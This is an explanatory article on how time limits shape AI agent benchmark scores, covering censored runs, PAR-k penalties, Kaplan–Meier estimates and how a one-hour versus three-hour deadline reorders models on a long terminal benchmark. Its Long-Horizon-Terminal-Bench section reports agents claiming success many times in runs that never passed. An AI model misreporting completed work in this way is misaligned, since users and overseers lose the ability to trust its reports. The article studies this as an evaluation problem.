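# Time-limited solve rates in agent evaluations: late answers scored as misses, and what solved-time figures can show

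## How a timed agent run is scored

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to do things like run commands, edit files or click through a website. It uses the result of each action to choose the next. Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, by counting how many tasks each agent solves. An agent can keep trying for hours, so many evaluations set a time limit, after which the testing software stops the run or no longer accepts an answer. Any task the agent hasn't finished by then usually counts as a failure.

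The resulting score, the solve rate, depends on both the agent and the time limit. *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025), a notice from the maintainers of the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench, compares the agent to a student in an exam, who may do better with more time. Some benchmarks also publish how long the solved tasks took. Those times come only from runs that succeeded before the limit, so changing the limit changes them too, sometimes in an unexpected direction.

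### From the start of the clock to the score

A language model only produces text, so software called a harness passes it the task, executes the commands in its reply, returns the output, and repeats. An "agent" in a table of results is therefore a model paired with a harness, and the same model can be quick in one harness and slow in another. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran nine models on 82 hard tasks, once in a general-purpose harness called Terminus-2 and once in an AI company's harness, such as Claude Code or Codex. When runs were matched task by task, 42% hit the time limit in Terminus-2, compared with 26% in the companies' harnesses.

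The verifier is the program that checks whether the agent has solved the task. It normally inspects the results of the agent's work, not the agent's own account of it. The AI company Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends by writing that the flight is booked, while its score depends on whether the reservation exists in the database.

Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, call a task a timed exam, with an instruction, an environment to work in, a known-correct solution, a set of tests, and limits on processors, memory and time. On this view, the time limit is part of the task, like the wording of the instruction.

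Harbor, an open-source framework from the makers of Terminal-Bench, starts a run by building a container, an isolated computing environment with the task's files in place. It then sets up the agent and gives it the instruction. When the agent stops on its own or the time limit cuts it off, a test script examines the container and writes a number, the reward, to a file. In Terminal-Bench the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. *OpenComputer* (2026), a benchmark of tasks in desktop applications, gives partial credit. Its harness tries to save the agent's work, runs a list of checks, and scores the fraction that pass.

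Evaluators start and stop the clock at different points. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026), a paper on agents that operate graphical interfaces, starts it at the first call to the model and keeps it running through everything that follows, including waiting, error recovery and verification. A Harbor task file sets separate limits for the agent and the verifier (120 seconds each in the documentation's sample), so a slow test script does not reduce the agent's time. A published solve time may or may not include verification, so it helps to find out which before comparing it with another.

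### The ways a run can end

Suppose the limit is 60 minutes. The agent may finish in time with a correct answer, called a credited answer, or with a wrong one. It may still be working when the hour is up, which makes the run a timeout. Or the test itself may break because the container crashes or the model's provider drops the connection. A solve rate counts the credited answers and groups the other three outcomes together.

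The mix of failures scored as misses varies a good deal from agent to agent. *ClawBench* (2026) gave agents 30 minutes for each of 153 everyday online tasks. GLM-5 reached the limit without passing in 48.4% of its runs, while Qwen 3.5 did so in only 5.2%. GLM-5's failed runs typically lasted 1,829 seconds, the full half hour plus a little overhead. Claude Sonnet 4.6's failed runs typically lasted 540 seconds, less than the 698 seconds of its successful ones. Both models failed often, GLM-5 mostly by running out of time and Sonnet mostly by stopping early without a solution. In 1,476 runs on the harder tasks of Harbor-Index, Shi and colleagues counted 453 timeouts with no answer, 361 near misses and 445 answers that were far off.

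A wrong answer delivered in time shows that the agent failed that attempt. A timeout shows much less, because the agent may have been two minutes from the right answer, an hour from a wrong one, or repeating the same steps without progress. Preventing that last case is one reason for having limits. *Setting Limits*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's documentation for its testing software Inspect, warns that a model can get stuck on a task with no realistic prospect of completing it.

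Statisticians call a run stopped at the time limit right-censored, because its solve time, if it has one, is known only to exceed the limit. The recorded time is the time of the cut-off, and *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* notes that it does not estimate how long the agent would eventually have needed. *PhAIL* (2026), a benchmark for robots, treats hard failures and timeouts differently. It gives a hard failure an infinite solve time, since more time would not have helped. It records a timeout as censored because "the policy was working when we stopped watching it" (the policy is the program that controls the robot). An ordinary solve rate counts both as zero, so readers cannot tell them apart from the score.

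Faults in the task itself cause some timeouts. Human reviewers examined four tasks that Shi and colleagues had converted from the GAIA2 benchmark and found that the verifier was waiting for simulated events that the converted software never triggered. Every run on those tasks would time out, whatever the agent did and however long it had.

When the infrastructure breaks during a run, evaluators must also decide whether to count the run at all. Buchanan and colleagues kept only passes, completed wrong answers and timeouts in their analysis of how runs end, which excluded roughly 27% of the trials. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) instead kept every error in the denominator and counted failed installations as failures. This choice can affect the solve rate more than the agent does. If 40 runs out of 100 end in credited answers and 27 break, the solve rate is 40%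 with the broken runs included and 55% without them.

Dropping broken runs is reasonable if they break at random, but an hour-long run has more time to lose its connection than a five-minute one. If long runs break more often, dropping them disproportionately removes slow attempts and makes the agent look faster than it is. A third option is to retry broken runs. Harbor makes no retries by default, but it lets an operator rerun trials that ended in an error, selected by error type.

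A "timeout" in a log can mean that the tests ran out of time rather than the agent. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* reports five Terminal-Bench tasks where this happened. The same five failed this way in two harnesses and at every effort level, and did so again in a rerun that gave the agent and the tests an hour each.

### What happens at the limit, and what the limit counts

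Benchmarks also differ in how they treat an agent's work when time runs out. The harness may discard it, so that only an answer submitted before the deadline can earn credit. Or the verifier may grade the unfinished work. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) does this, scoring whatever files exist after five hours. A run that times out can therefore pass, and Buchanan and colleagues report that 11.8% of the timed-out runs they graded did. In those runs, the agent had not stopped by the time limit, but the work it had done by then earned credit.

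An agent run can have limits other than time. The Inspect documentation from UK AISI lists limits on clock time, working time, messages, turns, tokens and cost. A turn is one reply from the model, and a token is a fragment of text, often a short word or part of one. Working time is clock time minus waiting, so if an agent waits ten minutes because a provider is temporarily refusing requests during heavy traffic, those minutes count towards a clock limit but not a working-time limit. Inspect can undercount working time, so the documentation recommends setting a clock limit as a backstop. Its example allows ten minutes of working time within thirty minutes of clock time.

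Token limits remove the speed of the provider's servers from the comparison, but the evaluator has to decide whether to count every token, only those the model writes, or a weighted mix of the two. An agent that rereads a long conversation at every turn will reach a limit on total tokens much sooner than a limit on written tokens.

Runs often have several limits, and the one that ends a run may not be the headline limit. *SWE-Serve* (2026), a software engineering benchmark, allowed 210 minutes and 350 steps. Of the 42 attempts that failed at a limit, 15 ran out of time and 27 ran out of steps. Each action can also have its own limit. *AgenticDataBench* (2026), which tests agents on data analysis, separates runs that exceeded the overall limit on steps or time from failures in which one step took too long. Both kinds of failure were most common in its marketing tasks, mainly because the agents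 kept reloading data files of about a gigabyte.

### Solve rates, solve curves and solved times

All of this makes a single percentage hard to interpret without the limit beside it. The solve rate at time *t* puts the limit into the definition:

solve rate at time *t* = credited answers by time *t* ÷ all runs attempted

The solve rate's denominator includes wrong answers and timeouts, and it stays the same as *t* grows. Plotting the solve rate against time gives the solve curve, which can rise or stay flat but never fall. The horizontal axis can also show steps or tokens instead of minutes.

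Buchanan and colleagues, who extended Terminal-Bench's time limits up to 32-fold, explain how to read such a curve. Their curves show the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds, but the reading is the same. A curve further to the left means the agent needs less time for the tasks it solves. The height at the right-hand end shows how much the agent solves with the largest time allowance. If the curve flattens below 100%, the extra time was no longer producing solutions.

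Solved time is the time a run took to reach a credited answer, so it exists only for runs that succeeded. The number of runs in an average of solved times therefore changes with the agent and the time limit.

Suppose two agents attempt the same ten tasks with a limit of 60 minutes per task. Agent A solves four of them, in 5, 10, 15 and 20 minutes. Agent B solves the same four in 4, 8, 12 and 16 minutes, and three more in 40, 50 and 55 minutes. B solves 70% of the tasks to A's 40%, and takes a fifth less time than A on every task they both solve.

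Yet A has the lower median solved time. Its four solved tasks have a median of 12.5 minutes, while B's seven have a median of 16 minutes. A leaderboard that lists median solved time would show A as the faster agent. B looks slower because it solved three tasks that A did not, and those three took a long time. A's failures on the same tasks don't affect its median, because a failed run has no solved time.

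A replay applies a shorter time limit to the same records. Neither agent has to run again, because the arrival time of each answer is already known.

| Time limit | A: solve rate | B: solve rate | A: median solved time | B: median solved time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 40% | 40% | 12.5 min | 10 min |
| 45 minutes | 40% | 50% | 12.5 min | 12 min |
| 50 minutes | 40% | 60% | 12.5 min | 14 min |
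| 60 minutes | 40% | 70% | 12.5 min | 16 min |

With a 30-minute limit, the agents tie at 40%, and B's median solved time drops from 16 minutes to 10. B appears faster only because the shorter limit scores three of its correct answers as misses. The order of the two medians flips at a limit between 45 and 50 minutes, when B gets credit for its sixth task.

The solve curves reflect what happened better, since B's curve is never below A's between zero and 60 minutes. Comparing the agents only on the four tasks both solved also gives a sensible result, a median of 10 minutes for B against 12.5 for A, but it ignores the three tasks that only B solved. Penalised and restricted averages, which count each unsolved run as taking at least the full limit, would also put B ahead.

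But a solve curve doesn't show what an agent would have solved with more time. B's curve is flat from minute 16 to minute 40, so anyone who stopped the test at 30 minutes might have concluded that B had solved all it could. A limit longer than 60 minutes would not have helped A if it gave wrong answers on its other six tasks after 25 minutes, but it might have if the harness cut off all six runs at the hour.

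A replay also assumes that the agent would have worked the same way under the shorter limit. An agent told it has 30 minutes may skip its last round of checks and submit sooner, or give up on a slow approach it would otherwise have finished. The table's figures are therefore exact for these recorded runs but only a prediction for new ones.

The first question is how much a deadline changes the solve rates of real agents, and whether it changes which agent scores highest. The second is what solved times can be used for, since they all come from runs that finished before the deadline.

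## Solver competitions: how unfinished runs enter the statistics

People who compare programs for logic problems have long had to decide how to treat runs that never finished. The best-known of these problems is satisfiability, or SAT. A SAT solver takes a formula made of true-or-false variables joined by "and", "or" and "not", and must find values that make the whole formula true or prove that none exist. Xu, Hutter and colleagues (2011) note in *SATzilla*, an article on software that picks a solver to suit each formula, that one run can take weeks while another on a formula of the same size takes milliseconds. They could not wait for every run to finish, so they stopped any that reached 1,200 seconds of processor time. The main track of the 2026 SAT Competition allows 5,000 seconds, according to its *Competition Tracks* page.

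### The missing running times

A solver run stopped at the cut-off is right-censored, like an agent run that times out. A complete record of a run therefore includes when it ended and whether it ended in a solution or at the cut-off. Xu and colleagues point out that actuaries also work with censored data, because they estimate lifespans from records in which many of the people are still alive.

Two common shortcuts ignore the mark. One drops the stopped runs and averages the rest, and the other treats the cut-off as their true running time. *Machine Learning for Online Algorithm Selection under Censored Feedback* (Tornede, Bengs and Hüllermeier, 2021) explains that both underestimate the true runtime. Suppose agent A from the earlier example, which solved four tasks in 5, 10, 15 and 20 minutes, would have needed three hours for each of the six it left unsolved. Its true average would be 113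 minutes, but dropping the six runs gives 12.5 minutes, and counting them at 60 minutes each gives 41.

Real gaps can be much wider. In *Too much information*, Krüger, Lorenz and Wörz (2022) took formulas that a leading SAT solver had solved in at most 95 minutes and added some of the intermediate results it had derived along the way. The solver then ran for more than ten days on some of the extended formulas, even though one would expect the additions to help.

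One response is to estimate the missing times. Xu and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicts running time from features of the formula, at first treating the cut-off as the true time of every stopped run. They then used the model to predict how long each stopped run would have taken, given that it outlasted the cut-off, refitted the model to those predictions, and repeated the process until the predictions stabilized. Tornede, Wever and colleagues (2020), in *Run2Survive*, object that this method assumes a normal distribution, while solver times tend to have a long tail of extreme values. They find that it often does no better than treating the cut-offs as the true times. In some of the benchmark data they used, more than 70% of the runs were stopped at the cut-off, so any estimate of the average time would depend more on the assumed distribution than on the measurements.

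### Averages with a charge for each unsolved run

Competition organisers mostly avoid guessing. They charge every unsolved run a fixed amount of time and average over all the runs. With *T* for the time limit, the two usual formulas are:

restricted mean time = (sum of solved times + *T* × unsolved runs) ÷ all runs

PAR-*k* = (sum of solved times + *k* × *T* × unsolved runs) ÷ all runs

PAR stands for penalised average runtime, and PAR-1 is the same as the restricted mean. Agent A's solved runs took 50 minutes in total, and its six unsolved runs add 60 minutes each, so its restricted mean is 410 ÷ 10, or 41.0 minutes. Agent B solved seven tasks in 185 minutes, and its three unsolved runs add 180, so its restricted mean is 365 ÷ 10, or 36.5 minutes.

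| Figure (minutes) | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean solved time | 12.5 | 26.4 |
| Restricted mean time (PAR-1) | 41.0 | 36.5 |
| PAR-2 | 77.0 | 54.5 |
| PAR-10 | 365.0 | 198.5 |
| Total time per solved task, if every unsolved run lasts to the limit | 102.5 | 52.1 |
| Time by which half of all tasks are solved | never | 40 |

The restricted mean is the average wait for a user who gives up on a task after an hour. Agent A's restricted mean of 41.0 minutes is the exact average time spent under a one-hour limit, but it is too low as an estimate of how long the agent needs to solve a task.

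Total time per solved task is closer to the running time a user needs for each solution. Over a long series of similar tasks, agent A uses 102.5 minutes per solution, about twice as much as B. The time by which half of all tasks are solved requires no penalty for failures. B reached that point at 40 minutes, and nothing after the hour could change that figure. A did not solve half of its tasks within the hour.

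PAR-2 is a score, not an actual waiting time, and *k* sets the weight of coverage (the share of tasks solved) relative to speed. Suppose an agent solves one more task in the last second before a 60-minute limit. At *k* = 1, its total stays the same, because the run counts as 60 minutes either way. At *k* = 2, the total falls by 60 minutes, as much as if the agent had solved six other tasks ten minutes faster each, and at *k* = 10 it falls by 540 minutes.

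Under the 2026 rules of SMT-COMP, a competition for solvers that handle arithmetic and other theories as well as plain logic, a solver derived from another one can win only if it improves the original's PAR-2 score by at least 10%. To meet that standard, a new version of agent A would have to lower its score from 77.0 to 69.3. If it solved the same four tasks as A instantly, its score would only fall to 72.0. If it solved a fifth task at 40 minutes and was no faster on the other four, its score would fall to 69.0.

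The SAT Competition ranks solvers by PAR-2. The Pseudo-Boolean Competition, whose problems use weighted sums of true-or-false variables, adopted PAR-2 for its main rankings in 2026. Its organisers previously ranked solvers by the number of problems solved and used total time only to break ties. That amounts to using PAR-*k* with *k* so high that no gain in speed can make up for one unsolved problem. The organisers kept the old method as a secondary ranking.

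### When the penalty changes the order

*Compositional Automata Learning of Timed Synchronous Systems* (Chen, Liu and Zhang, 2026) compares three methods for working out the rules of a timed system by querying it from outside. Two build a single model of the whole system, one using observation tables (TOT) and the other classification trees (TCT). The third, the researchers' own compositional learning (CL), builds a separate model for each component. Every method had 300 seconds for each of 240 randomly generated systems.

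| Method | Solved, of 240 | Mean solved time (s) | PAR-1 (s) | PAR-2 (s) | PAR-10 (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOT | 89 | 19.6 | 196.0 | 384.8 | 1,894.8 |
| TCT | 175 | 20.8 | 96.4 | 177.7 | 827.7 |
| CL | 213 | 23.3 | 54.4 | 88.2 | 358.2 |

The mean solved times are derived from the published PAR-1 scores and solved counts, and their order is the exact reverse of the order in every other column. CL would rank last on solved time alone, although it solved more than twice as many systems as TOT.

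Raising *k* by one increases a method's PAR score by the time limit multiplied by its share of unsolved runs, so the score rises most for the method with the most unsolved runs. The choice of *k* can therefore change the order of two methods only when one has the lower PAR-1 score and the other solves more runs. CL had both the lowest PAR-1 score and the fewest unsolved runs. Chen and colleagues take the unchanged order under *k* = 1, 2 and 10 as a sign that the comparison is robust, but the PAR-1 scores and solved counts already determined that order.

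In one part of the same data, the ranking depends on *k*. The 240 systems form eight groups of 30, and one group has unusually long time constants in its rules. In that group, TCT solved all 30 systems with a PAR-1 of 21.6 seconds, while CL solved 29 with a PAR-1 of 19.6, so CL leads at *k* = 1. At *k* = 2, CL's single timeout adds ten seconds to its score, and TCT leads by 21.6 to 29.6.

*The QBF Gallery 2023* (Heisinger, Pulina and Seidl, 2026) reports on solvers for quantified Boolean formulas, which extend SAT with "for every" and "there exists". In the track for the most widely supported format, each solver had 900 seconds for each of 377 formulas. QUTE and PEDANT both solved 42. Their PAR-2 scores, where lower is better, were 1,610.04 seconds for QUTE and 1,617.05 for PEDANT. Unsolved runs add the same amount to both scores, so the difference comes entirely from the time each solver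 took on the 42 formulas it solved.

| Solver | Solved, of 377 | Mean solved time (s) | PAR-1 (s) | PAR-2 (s) | PAR-10 (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAQE-PRE | 231 | 237 | 493.8 | 842.4 | 3,630.7 |
| CAQE-BLOQQER | 209 | 93 | 452.8 | 853.9 | 4,062.4 |
| QUTE | 42 | 95 | 810.3 | 1,610.0 | 8,007.9 |
| PEDANT | 42 | 158 | 817.3 | 1,617.1 | 8,014.9 |
| MINIQU-Q-DL | 45 | 291 | 827.3 | 1,619.9 | 7,960.5 |

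Heisinger and colleagues published the solved counts and PAR-2 scores, and the other columns are calculated from them. MINIQU-Q-DL solved three more formulas than QUTE or PEDANT but took much longer, so it ranks below both at *k* = 2 and above both at *k* = 10. The order at the top of the table also depends on the penalty. CAQE-PRE and CAQE-BLOQQER are versions of the same solver that simplify the formula in different ways before solving it. CAQE-PRE comes first under PAR-2, but any *k* below about 1.8 would have put CAQE-BLOQQER ahead.

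The tie between QUTE and PEDANT also depends on the test conditions. A separate table, for an experiment on simplifying formulas in advance, lists 39 solved for QUTE and 42 for PEDANT. Those counts appear to cover only 356 formulas, because the organisers had removed 21 that at least one of the simplifying tools failed to process. When the organisers raised the memory allowance from 8 to 100 gigabytes, PEDANT solved 45 formulas and QUTE still solved 42. Both solvers repeated their original 42 when rerun under the same settings, but another solver, DYNQBF, solved 70 formulas in one run and 59 in the next.

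The choice of *k* depends on how much the evaluator cares about coverage, so no single value is correct. Reporting the restricted mean, the time limit and the unsolved share is more useful than reporting a single penalised score, because readers can use those three numbers to calculate PAR-*k* for any *k*.

### Solve curves and the Kaplan–Meier estimator

Solver researchers also plot the number of problems solved against time. Heisinger and colleagues sort each solver's solved formulas from fastest to slowest and draw a mark for each one, with the running count on the horizontal axis and the time on the vertical. Timeouts get no mark. The solver whose line reaches furthest to the right solved the most formulas. Each solver's formulas are sorted separately, so the fortieth marks on two lines may stand for different formulas. Swapping the axes and dividing the count by the total number of formulas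 turns the plot into a solve curve.

Chen and colleagues plot solutions found against time. TOT and TCT find solutions faster than CL at first, but CL later overtakes them and finishes ahead. With a short enough time limit, CL would have ranked behind them.

On such a plot, the restricted mean is the area between the solve curve and the 100% line, up to the time limit. For agent B, the unsolved share is 100% for the first four minutes, 90% for the next four, and so on down to 30% for the last five. Multiplying each share by its duration and adding the results gives 36.5 minutes again.

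A plain solve curve works when every run had the same time limit. Krüger and colleagues had to manage without one. To stop the very long runs from using up their computers, they gave each run its own limit, 5,000 seconds plus a random extra that averaged 12 hours. If a run stopped unsolved after three hours, nobody knows whether to count it as solved at ten. They used the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which lets each run contribute for as long as it was under observation:

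estimated unsolved share at time *t* = product of (1 − *d* ÷ *n*) over every moment up to *t* at which a run was solved

Here *d* is the number of runs solved at that moment and *n* is the number still going just before it.

For example, Agent B's first solution comes at 4 minutes, when ten runs are going, so the unsolved share becomes 9/10. The second comes at 8 minutes, when nine runs are going, so the share becomes 9/10 × 8/9, or 8/10. After the solutions at 12 and 16 minutes, the share is 60%. Suppose a power cut at 30 minutes stops two of the six remaining runs, one that would have solved the task at 50 minutes and one that would have timed out. Four runs are left when the next solution comes at 40 minutes, so the share falls to 60% × 3/4, or 45%. Three are left when another solution comes at 55 minutes, so the share falls to 45% × 2/3, or 30%.

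The estimated solve rate at one hour is therefore 70%, the same rate B achieved without the power cut. Counting the two interrupted runs as failures gives 60%, and dropping them gives 75%. The match is exact because the power cut happened to interrupt one run that would have succeeded and one that would have timed out. With other pairs of runs, the estimate would be above or below 70%.

It also matters that the power cut had nothing to do with how the runs were going. Suppose an operator had looked at the six runs at 30 minutes and stopped two that seemed stuck, and that both would in fact have timed out. The same calculation would then give B a solve rate of 85%. The estimator assumes that stopped runs had the same prospects as those that continued, but these two had no chance of finishing in time. Krüger and colleagues met the assumption by drawing their limits at random. They excluded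 five formulas on which the solver had run out of memory, because they could not know how it would have done with enough memory. One coding study of AI agents halted before its slow runs had finished, so slowness and stopping appear to be linked there.

When all runs share one limit and nothing else interrupts them, the Kaplan–Meier calculation gives the same numbers as simple counting. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, applied it to language-model agents that could end the run at any of 20 steps by taking a small reward, or hold out for a larger one. Every agent that held out reached the same final step, so the curve is the share of agents still waiting at each step. They also report a restricted mean of 16.47 steps. A longer time is better here because the event they timed, taking the small reward, was a failure.

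### Wrong answers

Solver statistics treat an unsolved run as an unfinished one, which is usually correct. Every unsolved run on Chen and colleagues' 240 systems was a timeout. The SAT Competition requires main-track solvers to supply a certificate for each answer so that a separate program can check it. Heisinger and colleagues disqualified a solver for giving inconsistent results. AI agents, by contrast, often finish early with a wrong answer, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did in many of its failed runs on ClawBench.

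A wrong final answer ends the run for good, so the run should not be treated as censored, even though no solve time was observed. Suppose agent A attempts ten tasks. By 12 minutes it has solved two, which puts the unsolved share at 80%, and at 12 minutes it gives wrong final answers to six others. If those six runs are treated as censored, only two runs remain in the calculation. When A solves one at 15 minutes, the estimated unsolved share halves to 40%, and when it solves the other at 20 minutes, the share falls to zero. The Kaplan–Meier estimate is then that A solves every task within 20 minutes, although it got six of the ten wrong.

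The right quantity here is the cumulative incidence of solving, the probability that a run has ended in a credited answer by a given time:

cumulative incidence at time *t* = sum of (share of runs still going × *d* ÷ *n*) over every moment up to *t* at which a run was solved

Wrong answers now reduce the share of runs still going. For agent A, the solutions at 5 and 10 minutes add 10 percentage points each. The wrong answers at 12 minutes cut the share still going from 80% to 20%. The solution at 15 minutes then adds 20% × 1/2, or 10 points, and the one at 20 minutes adds the last 10. The total is 40%, which is A's ordinary solve rate. When all runs have the same time limit, cumulative incidence is the ordinary solve curve, and an evaluator can get it by counting. Evaluators need the longer formula only when some runs also stopped early for unrelated reasons.

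Rascoussier, Billot and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime Solver Evaluation with a Normalized Signed Primal Integral*, apply the same principle to programs that keep improving a solution until time runs out. If a program crashes or stops without producing a valid solution, its run gets the worst possible score and still counts in every average. They also report the number of such runs separately, because the average alone doesn't show whether a program produced no valid solution or only poor ones.

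Early wrong answers also reduce the running time per solved task. The figure of 102.5 minutes for A assumed that its failed runs all lasted the full hour. If they each ended at 12 minutes, A used only 122 minutes in total, or 30.5 per solved task, which is less than B's 52.1. A's restricted mean stays at 41.0 minutes because that formula counts every unsolved run as a full hour. A user saves this time only if they can recognise a wrong answer when the agent delivers it.

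## A three-hour terminal benchmark: rankings at one hour and at three

An agent that declares a task finished too early usually loses its remaining time. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by running the verifier when an agent says it has finished and resuming the run if the work fails. The harness also runs the verifier every 30 minutes. The records therefore show how each run stood at one hour and at the three-hour limit, so readers can see how the ranking changes with a shorter deadline.

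### Tasks, checkpoints and completion claims

The benchmark has 77 command-line tasks. In 30, the agent sees examples of what a scientific or engineering program produces and has to write a program that behaves the same way on hidden cases. The other 47 include repairing broken data-analysis software, reproducing published experiments and playing long games. The verifier gives each run a reward between 0 and 1, with partial credit, and a task counts as solved at 0.95 or above. Li and colleagues tested 15 models and scored 1,145 runs, about one per model per task. They chose the three-hour limit "for cost reasons".

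The first version of *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) allowed 90 minutes per task instead of three hours. It had 46 tasks, and 518 of the 660 unresolved runs were timeouts. Most of those runs were not close to done, since their average reward was between 0.10 and 0.35, depending on the model. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 7 of the 46 tasks in the first version and 14 of a nearly identical set of 47 in the second. The extra 90 minutes are not the only possible cause of that increase, because the second version also repaired faulty tasks and let agents continue after falsely claiming to have finished.

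Li and colleagues define the solve time as the first checkpoint at which the reward reaches 0.95. If a run fails the check at 60 minutes and passes at 90, the agent reached its solution sometime between the two. Statisticians call such a time interval-censored. Doctors have the same problem when a tumour is absent from one scan and present on the next. *Practical guidance for collecting reproducible time-to-event endpoints in retrospective observational oncology studies* warns that using the date of the later scan can bias a comparison when the gaps between scans are long or differ between groups.

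The gaps between checks probably differ between models. Li and colleagues report median solved times of 24 and 57 minutes, which half-hourly checks alone could not produce. The extra readings presumably come from checks that follow completion claims, and some models make far more claims than others. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's stronger model, typically made its first claim after 7 minutes. Hunyuan hy4, made by the Chinese company Tencent, often waited 90 to 150 minutes. If both models reached a solution at 65 minutes and only Astra claimed it, the benchmark would record Astra's solve at 65 minutes and hy4's at 90.

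This affects median times more than the ranking at one hour. Agents can keep working long after they reach a correct solution, but a solution in place at 60 minutes still passes the 60-minute check. The half-hourly checks miss only solutions that an agent reaches and then spoils before the next check. This can happen, since 65 runs, mostly in games and puzzles, ended with a reward more than 0.05 below their reward at 30 or 60 minutes.

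Most completion claims were wrong, and 92% came in runs that never passed. In runs they failed to solve, GPT-6 Astra claimed success 24 times on average and MiniMax M3 58 times. A harness that accepts the first claim as final would have ended each of those runs early and scored it as a wrong answer, but here most of them timed out. Agents sent back to work also learned that their solution was wrong. A user's agent might not get that help, so the solve rates apply to agents whose claims are checked while they work.

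### The solve curve

Across all models, Li and colleagues count 189 solves in 1,143 runs, a solve rate of 16.5% at three hours. The median solved time was 57 minutes. Of the solves, 42% came after the first hour and 21% after the second, so the second and third hours produced about 40 solves each. The combined solve rate was still rising at the three-hour limit, and a fourth hour would probably have added more solves.

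GPT-6 Astra made nearly all of its solves in the first hour. It had solved 27 tasks by 30 minutes, 34 by one hour and 36 by three hours, for solve rates of 35.1%, 44.2% and 46.8%. (The final leaderboard lists 37, because the two counts can differ by one task per model.) The other models together made only about half of their 153 solves in the first hour.

Partial rewards show a late change that isn't visible in GPT-6 Astra's solve count. On the 47 tasks that don't involve imitating a program, Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol both had an average reward of 0.53 after one hour. After three hours, Sol had reached 0.58 and Astra 0.56, a difference too small to settle which is better.

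### Would a one-hour limit reorder the models?

According to Li and colleagues, a one-hour limit would move hy4 from fourth place to ninth and DeepSeek V4 Pro from eighth to 13th. These rankings are exact for the recorded runs, but new runs of the same models might produce different ones.

hy4 solved 15 of 77 tasks, or 19.5%. The standard error of a solve rate *p* on *n* tasks is √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*), which here comes to about 4.5 percentage points, or three and a half tasks. Two standard errors in each direction give a range of 8 to 22 solved tasks. Kimi K3, in third place, solved 17. Gemini 3.8 Flash also solved 15, and GLM-5.3 came next with 12. The results are compatible with any order of those four. The tie with Gemini is hard to interpret for another reason too, since the two Gemini models ran in a different harness from the rest.

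That standard error treats the 77 tasks as a sample from a larger pool of similar tasks. The spread across repeated runs of these same 77 should be smaller, because an agent solves some tasks every time and others never. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on a fixed set of 500 software tasks. Two agents that solved a little over 20% had standard deviations of 1.0 and 1.8 percentage points between full runs. On 77 tasks with the same kind of variation, those figures would be about two and a half times as large, or about 2 to 3.5 tasks. Running hy4 again could therefore easily move it past Kimi K3 or behind GLM-5.3. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), which repeated each of its 432 setups five times, attributes about 54% of the variance in scores to differences between runs of the same setup.

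Comparing two models task by task is more precise, because every model faced the same tasks. The comparison uses only the tasks that one model solved and the other did not. If the models were equally good, each of these tasks would be equally likely to favour either one. Even if they all favour the same model, the probability of such a one-sided result is below 5% only when there are at least six of them (2 × 0.5⁶ = 3.1%). A difference of fewer than six solves therefore cannot be statistically significant at the 5% level. hy4 and Kimi K3 differ by two solves. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol differ by five on the leaderboard, so solve counts are not enough to establish which model is first.

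Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, turn such pairwise tests into a range of possible ranks. A model's best possible rank is one more than the number of models significantly better than it, and its worst is the total number of models minus the number significantly worse. At three hours, hy4's range covers at least third to sixth. It would be wider with their correction for making many comparisons at once.

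Differences are even smaller further down the table. The nine models below GLM-5.3, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, have 64 solves in total, about seven each. At one hour, the 14 models other than Astra have only about 76 solves in total, and a single task can move a model up or down several places. A fall of five places in this part of the table may amount to very few tasks.

hy4's lateness is much better supported than its rank. With a median solved time of 121 minutes, it made about half of its solves at or after that point, while at most two of GPT-6 Astra's 36 came after the first hour. A difference that large is very unlikely to be luck. A one-hour limit would cost hy4 at least about half of its solves and cost Astra almost nothing, even if nobody can say which places the middle models deserve. It is also worth knowing that several of the researchers, including the lead author, work at Tencent,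 whose own model is one of the two that gain most from the longer limit.

A replay also differs from a real one-hour test. In *OWE-Bench*, a set of 26 engineering tasks with limits of 4 to 18 hours, Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) started new runs under each limit, from 1/128 of the full time upwards. The models' order changed with the limit there too. GPT-6 Astra scored higher when time was short, but Claude Fable 5.2 led at the full limit by 54.6% to 44.2%. The Claude models chose to stop at about the same share of whatever limit they had, so a replay of their long runs would misrepresent how they perform under a shorter limit. Cole and colleagues also found that an agent's time limit can change its score even when the agent never reaches that limit.

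If the agents in Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0 paced themselves the same way, slow starters such as hy4 might do better in a true one-hour run than the replay suggests. Testing this would require rerunning the agents under a different limit, as Buchanan and colleagues did with Terminal-Bench.

### Slow steps and many steps

The time a model takes to reach a solution is the number of steps multiplied by the average time per step, where a step is one reply from the model and the commands in it. A model can therefore be late because it takes many steps or because its steps are slow.

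Time per step ranged from 23 seconds for MiniMax M3 to 141 seconds for hy4, so three hours is enough for about 470 steps by MiniMax M3 but only 77 by hy4. Solves by hy4 took a median of 58 steps, while those by DeepSeek V4 Pro took a median of 147 steps and 141 minutes, or roughly a minute per step. Both models solved tasks late and would drop five places under a one-hour limit, hy4 because its steps were slow and DeepSeek V4 Pro mainly because it took so many.

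The distinction matters when choosing a model because a provider can speed up slow replies with better hardware, without changing the model. An agent that needs 147 steps will still need them on a faster server. Slow steps can have other causes too. Depending on the model, agents spent between 48% and 76% of each run waiting for replies, which can be slow because the server is slow or because the model writes out a lot of reasoning first. hy4 made 79 calls in an average run and waited 103 minutes for the replies, about 78 seconds per call. Everything else, including the commands, took about another minute per step, so even with instant replies, hy4's steps would take longer than MiniMax's do now.

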